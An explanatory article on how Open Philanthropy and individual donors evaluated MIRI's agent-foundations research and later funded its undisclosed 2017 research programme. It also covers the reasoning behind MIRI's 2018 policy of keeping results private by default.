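# How donors funded MIRI's undisclosed research, and what became of it

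## MIRI and how funders judged its work while they could read it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mainly wrote about the problem, tried to interest intellectuals in it and helped run a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, much of which it published. In November 2018 MIRI announced that most new results would stay private unless it decided otherwise, and donors kept giving it millions of dollars a year. Before the announcement, donors had had several years to read its papers. The fullest record of how they judged those papers comes from Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest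 institutional funder, which commissioned academics to review the work and published many of the reviews.

Nate Soares ran MIRI in 2017. He had succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as executive director two years earlier, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Much of MIRI's outlook came from Yudkowsky, a senior research fellow. Malo Bourgon was chief operating officer. MIRI was small. Open Philanthropy's write-up of a 2016 grant put MIRI's budget at about $2 million a year.

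MIRI's central concern was alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Its research plan, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, argued that researchers could already do foundational work that would make aligned systems easier to build later. The largest group of questions ready for such work concerned how to design an agent that reasons well and behaves as intended even in situations its programmers never foresaw. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, explained how MIRI picked its problems. Its researchers usually imagined trying to design an aligned system with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for the parts they still wouldn't know how to do, rather than working backwards from an imagined disaster.

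### Logical induction

MIRI called this research agent foundations, and one example is its result on logical induction. Standard probability theory describes how to reason with missing information, but it assumes that the reasoner has already drawn every logical consequence of what it knows. The 10^100th decimal digit of π follows from the definition of π, so the theory puts the probability that this digit is a 7 at either 0 or 1, though nobody knows which. A sensible person would say one in ten, which the theory doesn't allow. An AI system faces the same problem when it has to predict what a long computation will output, or what a program like itself will do.

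*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and refines those probabilities over time. It defines doing this well by analogy with a stock market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter version of the analogy. Each statement φ is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so P_n(φ) = 50% means a price of 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time makes unlimited profits against these prices while risking only a limited sum.

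Two simple trading strategies show how much follows from this condition. Suppose the reasoner priced φ at 40 cents and "not φ" at 50 cents, day after day. A trader could buy one share of each for 90 cents and collect a dollar, since one of the two must be true. The condition rules out prices that leave this opening for ever, so in the long run the probabilities of a statement and its negation have to add up to 1. Now suppose the reasoner priced "the nth digit of π is 7" at 50 cents for every large n. A trader who sold all these shares would pay out a dollar about one time in ten and make an average of 40 cents a share. The price therefore has to move towards 10 cents, unless someone finds a quick way to compute the digits. The reasoner doesn't need a proof of the particular statement in either case. The algorithm finds such prices by brute force. It works through the possible trading strategies,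 caps the losses of each, and searches every day for prices at which all of them together can gain almost nothing.

None of this had a practical use, and MIRI did not claim otherwise. The guarantees hold only eventually, so a user cannot tell from them when the price of any one statement has become trustworthy, and no real computer could carry the search very far. Soares, replying to a complaint about the running time of an earlier algorithm in the same line of work, wrote that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms". No computer could run the existing theories of ideal reasoning, even given unlimited time, so an algorithm that could run in principle was progress, even if it was far too slow to use.

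### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy was then a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its staff had been talking with MIRI for years and had found the work hard to assess, partly because MIRI was outside academia and few people had the background to judge it. In 2016 they asked MIRI for results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, the sample favoured work by newer staff, because a funder needed to know what MIRI's next hire might produce. The sample also left out older work, some of which might have involved Paul Christiano, one of the four technical advisers who were to judge it. The other three were the machine-learning researchers Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers.

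| Result | Subject | Who assessed it |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (Fallenstein and Kumar) | How a proof system can reason about its own proofs | Two advisers, one outside reviewer |
| "Optimal Predictors" (Kosoy, unfinished draft) | Probabilities for unproved statements | Two advisers, two outside reviewers |
| "Inductive Coherence" (Garrabrant and others) | Probabilities that respect logical relations between statements | Two advisers, two outside reviewers |
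| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" (Garrabrant and others) | Learning from computations that take ever longer to finish | Two advisers, two outside reviewers |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Probabilities for unproved statements | Christiano and Daniel Dewey, after a presentation in person |

Dewey was Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Only he and Christiano assessed logical induction, which MIRI considered its best result. It was the one result that no outside reviewer saw, because there was no paper to send out and MIRI had asked for it to stay confidential for the time being.

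The paper on proof systems did well in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited" about it as safety research. This adviser expected real AI systems to reason by rules of thumb, using logic when it helped, and doubted that puzzles about systems that prove theorems about themselves would ever cause problems for real systems.

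"Asymptotic Convergence" fared worst. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive its main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert such as a postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a correct argument. This reviewer thought MIRI had not written a correct argument, because the main proof had gaps. MIRI accepted that the proof was lax and posted clarifications. The same reviewer found it close to self-defeating for a paper about reasoning with too little computing power to assume an unlimited amount. On "Inductive Coherence", a reviewer who was enthusiastic about the general area saw no reason why the properties in the paper were the right ones to want, and noted that the algorithm's running time was doubly exponential.

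After a day-long meeting, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It was less sure of the second conclusion than the first. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total amount of work under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

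Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates the award to August of that year and repeats that the funder had strong reservations about the research. Staff had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed most of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers, and thought a case could be made for any annual amount from zero to $1.5 million. They chose a sum that they felt would accurately signal their attitude. Most of their reasons for giving anything did not depend on the merit of the five results. MIRI had been writing in depth about the alignment problem since 2001, when hardly anyone else was. It drew new people into the field, it held unusual views that somebody ought to explore, and its senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review itself.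 The reviewers also might have been wrong, since Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year. After two years it would probably do a more in-depth review, and it would then want a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from a newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

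### What MIRI made of the reviews

MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and the criticisms mostly reasonable. Its main defence was that two of the reviewed papers each handled half of a larger problem. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical relations, so that two statements known to exclude each other never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" gave a way to respect observed patterns, as with the digits of π. Soares agreed that neither algorithm was interesting in itself. But MIRI had been surprised that the obvious methods for the two tasks did not fit together, and the attempt to reconcile them had led to logical induction.

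MIRI had also forecast the reviews before they went out. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, asked Soares how he expected the papers to fare. Soares gave a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would find "Inductive Coherence" good, 60% for "meh" and 20% for bad. He gave "Asymptotic Convergence" an 8% chance of "good". Those forecasts held up fairly well, but his forecast for the paper on proof systems did not. He gave it a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it got the best review of all. Foreseeing a cool reception shows that an organisation knows how its work looks from outside, but not that the work is better than it looks.

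Yudkowsky's comments, also written in advance, went further and implied that the reviewers were measuring the wrong thing. He thought that progress in AI safety at this stage consisted mainly of conceptual clarity, of getting people to see that a problem was open. He took difficult-looking mathematics from MIRI as a sign that MIRI was still confused. He expected the techniques that eventually mattered to have cores so simple that they would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. He had a point, since ideas often look easy once someone has stated them. But if a good result and a trivial one can look alike to a qualified outsider, then "a graduate student could do this in two days" is weak evidence against the work, and a funder loses one of the few tests it could apply.

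### Dewey's doubts and Soares's answer

Dewey had spent about 100 hours of the 2016 investigation trying to understand how agent foundations was supposed to make AI safer. In 2017, some months before the grant came up for renewal, he published his own view of the part that MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which included logical induction. The strongest argument he could construct for it was that advanced AI will have enormous effects and that, past some point, people may be unable to intervene. Designers without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason would make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so they would need that account first. Dewey agreed with much of this, including that existing theories were unsatisfactory, but he gave the research only about a 10% chance of helping significantly if it matured.

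Dewey first considered whether theory of this kind would apply to the systems people actually build. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone to fix or design one. The nearest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and it did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Few AI researchers had taken up MIRI's agenda either, though several had taken an interest in its other topics, such as how to build a system that accepts correction. Dewey admitted that this lack of uptake could mislead, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought was a real advance in philosophy. Together the two doubts brought his estimate to about 20%, assuming that little other alignment research took place. He then dropped that assumption. Training systems to reason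 in ways that people demonstrate or approve looked more promising to him and suited the machine learning of the day. If it worked, it would leave agent foundations little to add, so he halved his estimate to about 10%.

Given how high both sides believed the stakes were, Dewey's ten per cent was still a reason to take the work seriously. His estimate also reflected a good deal of deference to MIRI's researchers, whom he respected and who were much more hopeful than he was. He wanted the work to continue at roughly its current size so that people could find out whether it mattered more than it seemed to. He was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

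Soares replied that Dewey's summary of the case was decent but that he would change the emphasis. He thought a small flaw would lead to catastrophe much less often than to a system that failed to work, or one whose misalignment its developers could see but not repair. He feared early design choices that look minor but prove very hard to undo. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the C programming language with a null character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. He thought AIXI was a poor precedent to judge by, since it mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better comparison. He argued that probability theory helps engineers understand learning systems that only approximate it, and that a theory of uncertainty about logical facts might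 do the same for systems that reason about programs.

The two men held similar views of logical induction as mathematics. In his earlier comments on the reviews, Soares had traced the disagreement to two other questions, namely how hard it would be to align a system smarter than people without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI arrived first. Reading a proof can't settle either question. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of problems solved or not solved.

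### The 2017 grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the earlier rate. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described the grant as by far the largest contribution MIRI had ever received.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI sooner than planned, mainly because of one review. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* reports that a machine-learning researcher had read the work on logical induction, by then available as a paper, and thought very highly of it. The grant page does not name the researcher, but says that they were interested in AI safety, that at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated them "outstanding", and that they had a similar reputation in the wider field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found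 anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It added that it would not generally make such a grant to any lab on this ground alone, and that the review counted for so much because of the other points already in MIRI's favour. A lesser reason was that it had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had not, on balance, changed their views enough to alter the verdict, and it said that it remained sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But the case had become more robust for a weaker claim, that the research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. This was enough for a funder willing to make long-odds bets, and one strong advocate could establish it even if the average of all the reviews could not. Open Philanthropy now aimed to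 cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

### The individual donors

The other half had to come from elsewhere, mostly from individuals. MIRI's 2016 fundraiser missed its first goal by $160,000, according to *MIRI's November 2016 Newsletter*, on the Future of Life Institute's site. The following year went much better, and MIRI (2017) reported $2,504,625 from 358 donors by late December, including expected matching funds.

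Few of these people could commission a panel of professors. Some relied on Larks, a pseudonymous donor who reviewed the AI safety field each year in time for December giving and likened the job to a securities analyst's. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity* compares what each organisation produced in 2016 with what it had spent. Larks judged organisations rather than individual researchers, although a donor who admired logical induction could in principle have sent money directly to Scott Garrabrant, its lead author. Larks thought that judging the organisation helped keep it accountable.

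By this method, 2017 was a fairly weak year for MIRI. It had spent roughly $1.9 million and hoped to reach $3.5 million in 2019. Logical induction had been a significant part of why Larks endorsed MIRI the year before, but Larks could not credit it twice, and several of the new papers mainly explained old results more clearly, including the shorter account of logical induction. When Larks asked for the year's top achievements, MIRI pointed to posts on its online research forum. Larks found some of them interesting but declined to count them until someone wrote them up as papers, while conceding that a donor who did count them would think MIRI much more productive. Larks worried that MIRI might come to produce valuable work that outsiders could understand less and less. Even valuing the finished papers required what Larks called "considerable belief in their long-term vision", because so little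 of the research had an immediate application that could be used to check it.

Larks also had to decide what Open Philanthropy's grant implied. Donors who trusted Open Philanthropy's process could take the grant as a good sign about MIRI. But Open Philanthropy was now paying half of MIRI's costs, which was a reason to give elsewhere for anyone who thought MIRI's first million dollars did more good than its third.

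Other donors read the 2016 reviews and gave anyway. *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, by a donor who had talked with MIRI's researchers over about three years and read a fraction of their output, disputed the comparison to an unsupervised graduate student. The donor compared MIRI with doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford and thought it plausible that its output matched that of some of the most talented of them, a higher standard than Open Philanthropy's wording had suggested. If a competent reader could not see what the theory was for, either MIRI was building something useful and describing it badly, or there was not much to describe. Readers who had the papers and the training to follow the proofs still disagreed about which it was.

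## The research programme MIRI began in 2017

The papers that reviewers and donors disagreed about came from agent foundations. In April 2017, six months before Open Philanthropy awarded the larger grant, MIRI told supporters in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that it was also starting "new safety research directions that are very preliminary and exploratory". It expected to keep them private at least until late that year. Its staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at human level or above, might arrive sooner than they had expected. Soares handed much of the management to Bourgon so that he could spend more time on research.

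Supporters learned little more about the content for a year and a half. The fullest account came in November 2018, in a post called "2018 Update: Our New Research Directions" (MIRI, 2018). Several staff wrote it, and Soares endorsed it and supplied many of its ideas. The post traced the 2017 programme to separate ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, a researcher who had co-written the paper on proof systems that did best in the 2016 review. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work around 2015, when her colleagues did not know whether her intuitions would prove fruitful. The post described the aim of the work, gave three broad themes and mentioned the programming language used, but MIRI did not plan to release the technical details any time soon.

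### Deconfusion

MIRI called the aim deconfusion, which Soares explained as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples was infinity. At ten, he could ask how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to leave 8 equal to 0. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused.

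Georg Cantor cleared this up in the late nineteenth century. He counted two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off one to one. Someone who adds eight items to an endless list can still number all the items 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the size has not changed. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer. Removing every number above 8 from the list 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves eight numbers, while removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many. A student can now learn this without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, and Soares thought much of the value of deconfusion was that one person can pass it to another.

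His other main example was Michael Faraday, who discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic effects by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and condensed it into what Soares counted as three lines of equations, and after that the field could grow quickly. Soares said that most of MIRI's research at the time was "at best" comparable to Faraday's journal.

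The post also gave an example of something that still confused MIRI. Nobody needs to worry that a Go program will take over the world, however powerful its computer, apparently in part because the program reasons about a Go board and not about the world. Soares could not say exactly what the difference was. A hunter-gatherer's beliefs about a forest full of spirits seem to count as a model of the world and a chessboard does not, but accuracy can't be the reason, since ancient humans reasoned well without knowing any physics. Soares believed the alignment problem might start to look much easier once someone could state it precisely.

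Much of the case for MIRI rested on the idea of deconfusion. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, wrote that MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" without this concept, but that with it she thought MIRI was working directly on what looked like the critical problem.

### The three themes

MIRI described the first theme as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would offer an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. In gradient descent, a computer measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect that error, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions the network may perform very well, but nobody has chosen the individual numbers, and it is hard to tell what they do.

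Besides the difficulty of interpreting systems produced by gradient descent, MIRI worried that a system trained hard towards one target might come to pursue a different one internally. Soares compared this to evolution, which also improves its products in small steps without understanding them. Evolution selected for genes that spread, but it produced humans, who pursue things that used to go along with having children and who now use birth control. MIRI wanted a method as broadly applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start so that people could understand the resulting system and direct it at a chosen task. The method did not have to be as efficient or easy to use as machine learning. MIRI conceded that many ways of attempting this were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" but thought that its own had a chance.

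The second theme was to find "parts of cognition that can be very transparent as cognition". Early AI programs were transparent in a sense, because they followed rules that people had written in readable symbols, but they coped badly with messy tasks such as recognising objects. Neural networks do these tasks well, but they use large arrays of numbers, most of which do not match anything a person would recognise as a thought. MIRI did not want to return to the early programs or ignore the kind of processing that neural networks do. A fundraising post from December 2017 helps explain its aim. In it, MIRI (2017) argued that the developers of an AGI would need to know which problem each part of the system was working on and how the parts fitted together. It compared this to secure software, whose designers can explain simply why it has no unforeseen weaknesses.

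For the third theme, MIRI planned experiments on alignment problems "deeper" than those anyone had yet put into a computational environment, but it did not list the problems. Elsewhere in the post, in its pitch to job applicants, it said the research might, for example, shed light on whether there is a loophole-free way to set an upper limit on how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. Such a limit would presumably help a developer make sure that no part of a system searched harder than intended or for something unintended.

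When Bensinger (2018), a member of MIRI's staff, linked to the post on the forum LessWrong under the title *On MIRI's new research directions*, readers tried to fill in what it left out. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. Steiner argued that any model that can recognise cats will be complicated, so perhaps the complexity could be organised into reusable pieces, each about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. Another commenter, John Maxwell, thought that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" for two different things: finding the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function, as gradient descent tries to do, and what an agent does when it changes its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common. If so, a more transparent way of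 doing the first might not give anyone control over the second. The evolution example suggests a reply, because there a blind search of the first kind produced creatures that do the second. The commenters had no way to find out whether MIRI had a method that dealt with both.

### What Haskell and type theory suggest

All the new approaches relied on "high-level theoretical abstractions" to reason about the systems MIRI was building, so MIRI wrote a lot of its code in Haskell and often thought about the code in terms of type theory. Haskell is a programming language whose programs consist largely of mathematical functions, which always return the same output for the same input. Every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names", and a program whose types don't fit together will not compile. Type theory is the mathematical study of systems of types. In richer systems, a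 type can express a property such as "a list in ascending order", and a program that passes the type check is then proven to produce output with that property.

Anything more specific is inference. These tools suit people who want to establish how a program will behave from the way it is built. They are an unlikely choice for large experiments on neural networks, which researchers mostly run in other languages, and MIRI wrote that it was not particularly focused on deep neural networks. MIRI had already advertised, in *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016), for someone to develop theorem provers that could prove things about provers much like themselves, beginning with a strongly typed language implemented in itself. Fallenstein's paper on proof systems dealt with a similar subject. The 2017 programme may have grown out of this work, but MIRI did not say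 so.

An advertisement from spring 2017 fits this account less well. MIRI's *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* asked for people to replicate recent machine-learning papers and test alignment ideas related to machine learning, and did not mention Haskell. The programme may have changed afterwards, or the interns may have been meant for other work. MIRI had started a separate machine-learning agenda in 2016, the one from which Open Philanthropy had hoped to see impressive results. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the researchers working on that agenda left for other projects during 2017, and MIRI reduced its focus on it after finding the problems less obviously tractable than its other research.

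### Hiring engineers

Before the 2017 programme, MIRI only knew how to speed up its research by finding an unusual kind of mathematician. Agent foundations offered few signs of whether a line of thought was on track, so a new researcher needed a taste in problems very close to MIRI's own. The 2017 programme seemed to "give out its own guideposts". Researchers wrote software to test their intuitions and built tools to run such tests quickly, and a programmer could get clear answers to questions such as whether the code passed the type check or whether there was a proof. MIRI therefore thought that good engineers could contribute without so close a match in taste. It wanted people at the level of a strong Google programmer and did not ask for a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience. A type check can only show that a program meets the conditions somebody wrote down,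 so the researchers still had to judge whether those conditions had much to do with alignment.

In December 2017 MIRI set out to hire around ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. It had just hired the first two: Jesse Liptrap, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had worked at Google for four years, and Nick Tarleton, a former lead architect at a search start-up. To find more, it ran internships and invitation-only workshops for programmers. MIRI (2018) announced in September that one participant, Ben Weinstein-Raun, had joined from the self-driving car company Cruise Automation.

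Hiring lagged behind spending. In its fundraising post for 2018, MIRI (2018) reported that it had gained two research staff so far and called ten a "doable (though ambitious)" goal. It had originally forecast spending of about $3.5 million for 2019, but now expected to spend that much in 2018 because it had used unexpected donations for recruiting, new offices and higher salaries. James Payor, a programmer from a software start-up, joined at the end of the year, as MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced. In May 2019, MIRI wrote in *2018 in review* (2019) that six to eight hires by the end of that year were most likely.

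The best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, whose arrival MIRI (2018) announced in late November. Kmett was a Haskell developer who maintained many of the language's most widely used libraries and had popularised lenses, a tool for reading and changing one part of a large data structure. Jaan Tallinn, a long-time MIRI donor, provided the initial funding. MIRI used the announcement to appeal to other functional programmers, who work in languages like Haskell, because it thought their skills were particularly well suited to the new research.

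Kmett divided his time between helping MIRI recruit and his own project, a new language and tools to make it easier to write very complex programs with known desirable properties. MIRI described this project as independent of the 2017 programme and outside its core research. An outsider trying to infer the content of the private programme from the clues about Haskell and type theory might well have wrongly guessed something like Kmett's project.

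### Agent foundations in the same years

Agent foundations remained a major focus at MIRI, and much of the work was still public. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski published "Embedded Agency", which presented the field's problems as parts of one difficulty. Standard theories treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on, whereas a real agent is part of that world and smaller than it, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts with conflicting goals.

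MIRI also graded its progress on these problems each year, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives Garrabrant's forecasts for 2018, and the review that MIRI published the following May gives the results.

| Area | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 forecast | 2018 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory: how an agent should compare the actions open to it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
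| Embedded world-models: how an agent can model a world larger than itself | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation: how to build an agent that one can trust with a task | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment: how to keep an agent's parts from pursuing unintended goals | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Other | – | – | 2 | 2 |

The low grades for 2018 show how much less donors had to read than in 2016, when MIRI published its work on logical induction. They do not show that MIRI as a whole was making less progress, because they excluded research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, and more of the year's work stayed private than Garrabrant had expected when he made his forecasts.

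Soares thought the two programmes approached the same kind of problem from different angles. He told readers that if they were not excited about logical induction, they probably would not be excited by the new work either. The earlier reviews were therefore somewhat relevant to the new research, even though no reviewer had seen it. A donor who shared Dewey's doubts about whether this kind of theory would apply to real AI systems had little reason to expect the private work to resolve those doubts.

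### MIRI's confidence in 2018

In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI warned that experimenting means "most things tried don't work", and said it did not want to raise hopes of immediate success. By November 2018 it was more confident. Staff wrote in a post that month that they had seen the research open up one promising line of inquiry after another, and that none of them expected it to "die soon". Some hoped it might eventually offer ways to attack the whole list of basic alignment problems, at least for AI systems that carry out limited tasks. MIRI thought it "very possible" that, with the right new staff, it could clear up enough confusion before anyone built AGI and pass the understanding on to those who would need it.

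MIRI also acknowledged that it had few concrete results to point to. It called the research "blue sky" and guessed that most people outside MIRI would consider it of academic interest only. It did not expect the optimisation methods it was studying to be used soon for tasks such as sorting pictures of cats. For the moment, one had to judge progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. MIRI believed it knew which short-term achievements would indicate long-term progress, but the post did not list them, so supporters had no milestones to check.

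The post mentioned one specific result, a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which Soares had come across while working mainly on the new lines of research. The tiling problem is a question from agent foundations about how an agent can justifiably trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. Soares took this as a sign that separate strands of MIRI's work were starting to connect. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually. In May 2019 MIRI still listed it as forthcoming.

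## The 2018 decision to keep results private

The November 2018 post that described the 2017 programme also announced a policy that MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results discovered within the organisation would remain internal unless there was "an explicit decision to release those results", usually because MIRI expected a specific benefit to safety from releasing them. Until then, privacy had been a special arrangement for the 2017 programme.

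### What the policy covered

MIRI's policy required a reason to release a result, whereas computer science researchers normally publish unless somebody has a reason not to. The difference matters most for results that are harmless and only modestly interesting, which would stay private because nobody would have much reason to push for publishing them.

MIRI left most of the release procedure undefined. It did not name a person or committee to decide on releases, or set a date for reviewing results it had held back. It came closest to describing a process in a footnote about closed research retreats it had already held. Everyone at these retreats knew that ideas would not leave the room "except perhaps after some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process", and then only with the active support of everyone involved.

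MIRI had been cautious about publishing before. Salamon recalled in the same post that its staff "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before they released it. They had done something similar with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its reasoning.

MIRI still published some of its research after the 2018 decision. On 26 November, four days after the announcement, MIRI (2018) told newsletter readers that all of "Embedded Agency" was online, along with several new posts on decision theory and a set of exercises by Garrabrant for people who wanted to learn agent foundations. When Evan Hubinger, a machine learning researcher, later joined, he and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default. The policy therefore affected the 2017 programme most, where MIRI also planned to do most of its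 hiring.

In explaining the policy, Soares said he was trying to convey what he believed and not necessarily why, and was not offering an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to adopt the same policy. He added that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what MIRI was doing, and had now stopped making it a priority to try.

### Alignment insights that might speed up AI

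MIRI adopted the policy partly because it feared that an insight about alignment might also be a capabilities insight, one that makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. MIRI expected most of its impact to come from futures in which its research succeeded and gave AI developers a principled understanding of how to build a powerful system and aim it at a chosen task. An understanding that deep might also show them how to build more powerful systems. It is hard to tell in advance whether an idea will have this effect, because its consequences may take five or ten years to appear. MIRI concluded that it should be slow to release information, with "potentially very long delays".

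Soares used two analogies to explain what MIRI's results might turn out to be like. The harmless case was interval arithmetic. Computers store a limited number of digits, so they have to round numbers, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. A machine that keeps three decimal places stores one third as 0.333, and multiplying this by 3 gives 0.999. In interval arithmetic, the machine stores a lower and an upper bound instead. It records one third as lying between 0.333 and 0.334, and multiplying by 3 gives a result between 0.999 and 1.002. This takes more work, but the true answer is certain to lie within the bounds, and the user can see how large the error might be. The method is safer than ordinary arithmetic in one respect and no faster. If MIRI's results were like this, MIRI would want to spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

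Soares thought it "much less clear" that publishing MIRI's results widely would do good if they were like probability theory. No one can use probability theory alone to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog, and a programmer can build a neural network that does so without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. Someone who worked on probability centuries ago purely to reason more carefully could not have foreseen this.

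The worry is weaker if deep learning is already close to producing AGI, because a new theory would have little time to influence capabilities research. In that case, MIRI's results would matter mainly if developers could apply them directly to deep-learning systems. Many people at MIRI thought it at least plausible that AGI was this close. But they disagreed about how long it would take, and Soares did not want to commit MIRI to a course that was safe only if AGI came soon.

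This is hard to reconcile with the urgency that MIRI gave as its first reason for the policy. The sooner AGI comes, the less harm a leaked theory can do, and the more harm comes from withholding a useful safety result from the people building the system. Soares's uncertainty about the timing is a fair reason not to rely on a short timeline, but keeping results private is risky if AGI does arrive early. MIRI would then have to notice in time which of its results the developers needed and explain them to people who had never seen any of the groundwork.

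The argument also has to be consistent with MIRI's own guess that most outsiders would see no practical use in the new research. Anyone who shared the doubts of Open Philanthropy's advisers about agent foundations had little reason to fear that similar work would speed up deep learning. Soares could reply that probability theory also looked useless for this purpose, and that MIRI worried about what its ideas might lead to later. That is a good reason to be careful with a real breakthrough, but a weaker one for withholding the ordinary half-formed results that make up most of any research programme.

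MIRI cited no alignment result that had advanced capabilities, and it did not estimate how likely this was. Publishing an idea would do net harm only if the idea was powerful, other people were unlikely to find it soon, capabilities researchers noticed and used it, and the harm outweighed the benefit to safety. Soares argued that all four conditions could plausibly hold. That is enough to justify checking a result before publishing it, but whether it justifies keeping most results private depends on how probable each condition is.

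In a question under Bensinger's LessWrong post, a reader who went by "rk" compared MIRI's work with that of Paul Christiano, who was by then at OpenAI and working on ways to align systems built with roughly the existing methods of machine learning. If AGI needs fundamental new ideas, research into how intelligence works and how to control it may bring AGI closer, and people should share it cautiously. If it doesn't, research that applies only to systems of the existing kind can be public. rk thought that someone unsure which view was right could consistently support both MIRI and Christiano's group, each with its own rule on publication. On this reasoning, MIRI's secrecy followed from its view of what AGI would require and was not a rule for alignment research in general.

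### Thinking in closed rooms

MIRI's staff also believed that working in public made it harder for them to think. They knew that an idea about alignment might turn out to be dangerous, and according to MIRI many of them flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked through. That was most ideas, because working through the consequences takes a lot of effort. A researcher who intends to publish in effect looks only for ideas that are certain to be safe to share, and passes over those that are only probably safe. MIRI thought these neglected ideas "may well include most of the deep ideas" it was looking for.

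The policy was meant to let researchers come up with ideas before worrying about their dangers. A researcher could tell colleagues about a new idea immediately, and someone would consider the danger only if MIRI wanted to share it more widely. Soares wrote that this had helped even when the fears turned out on reflection to be "paranoid or silly".

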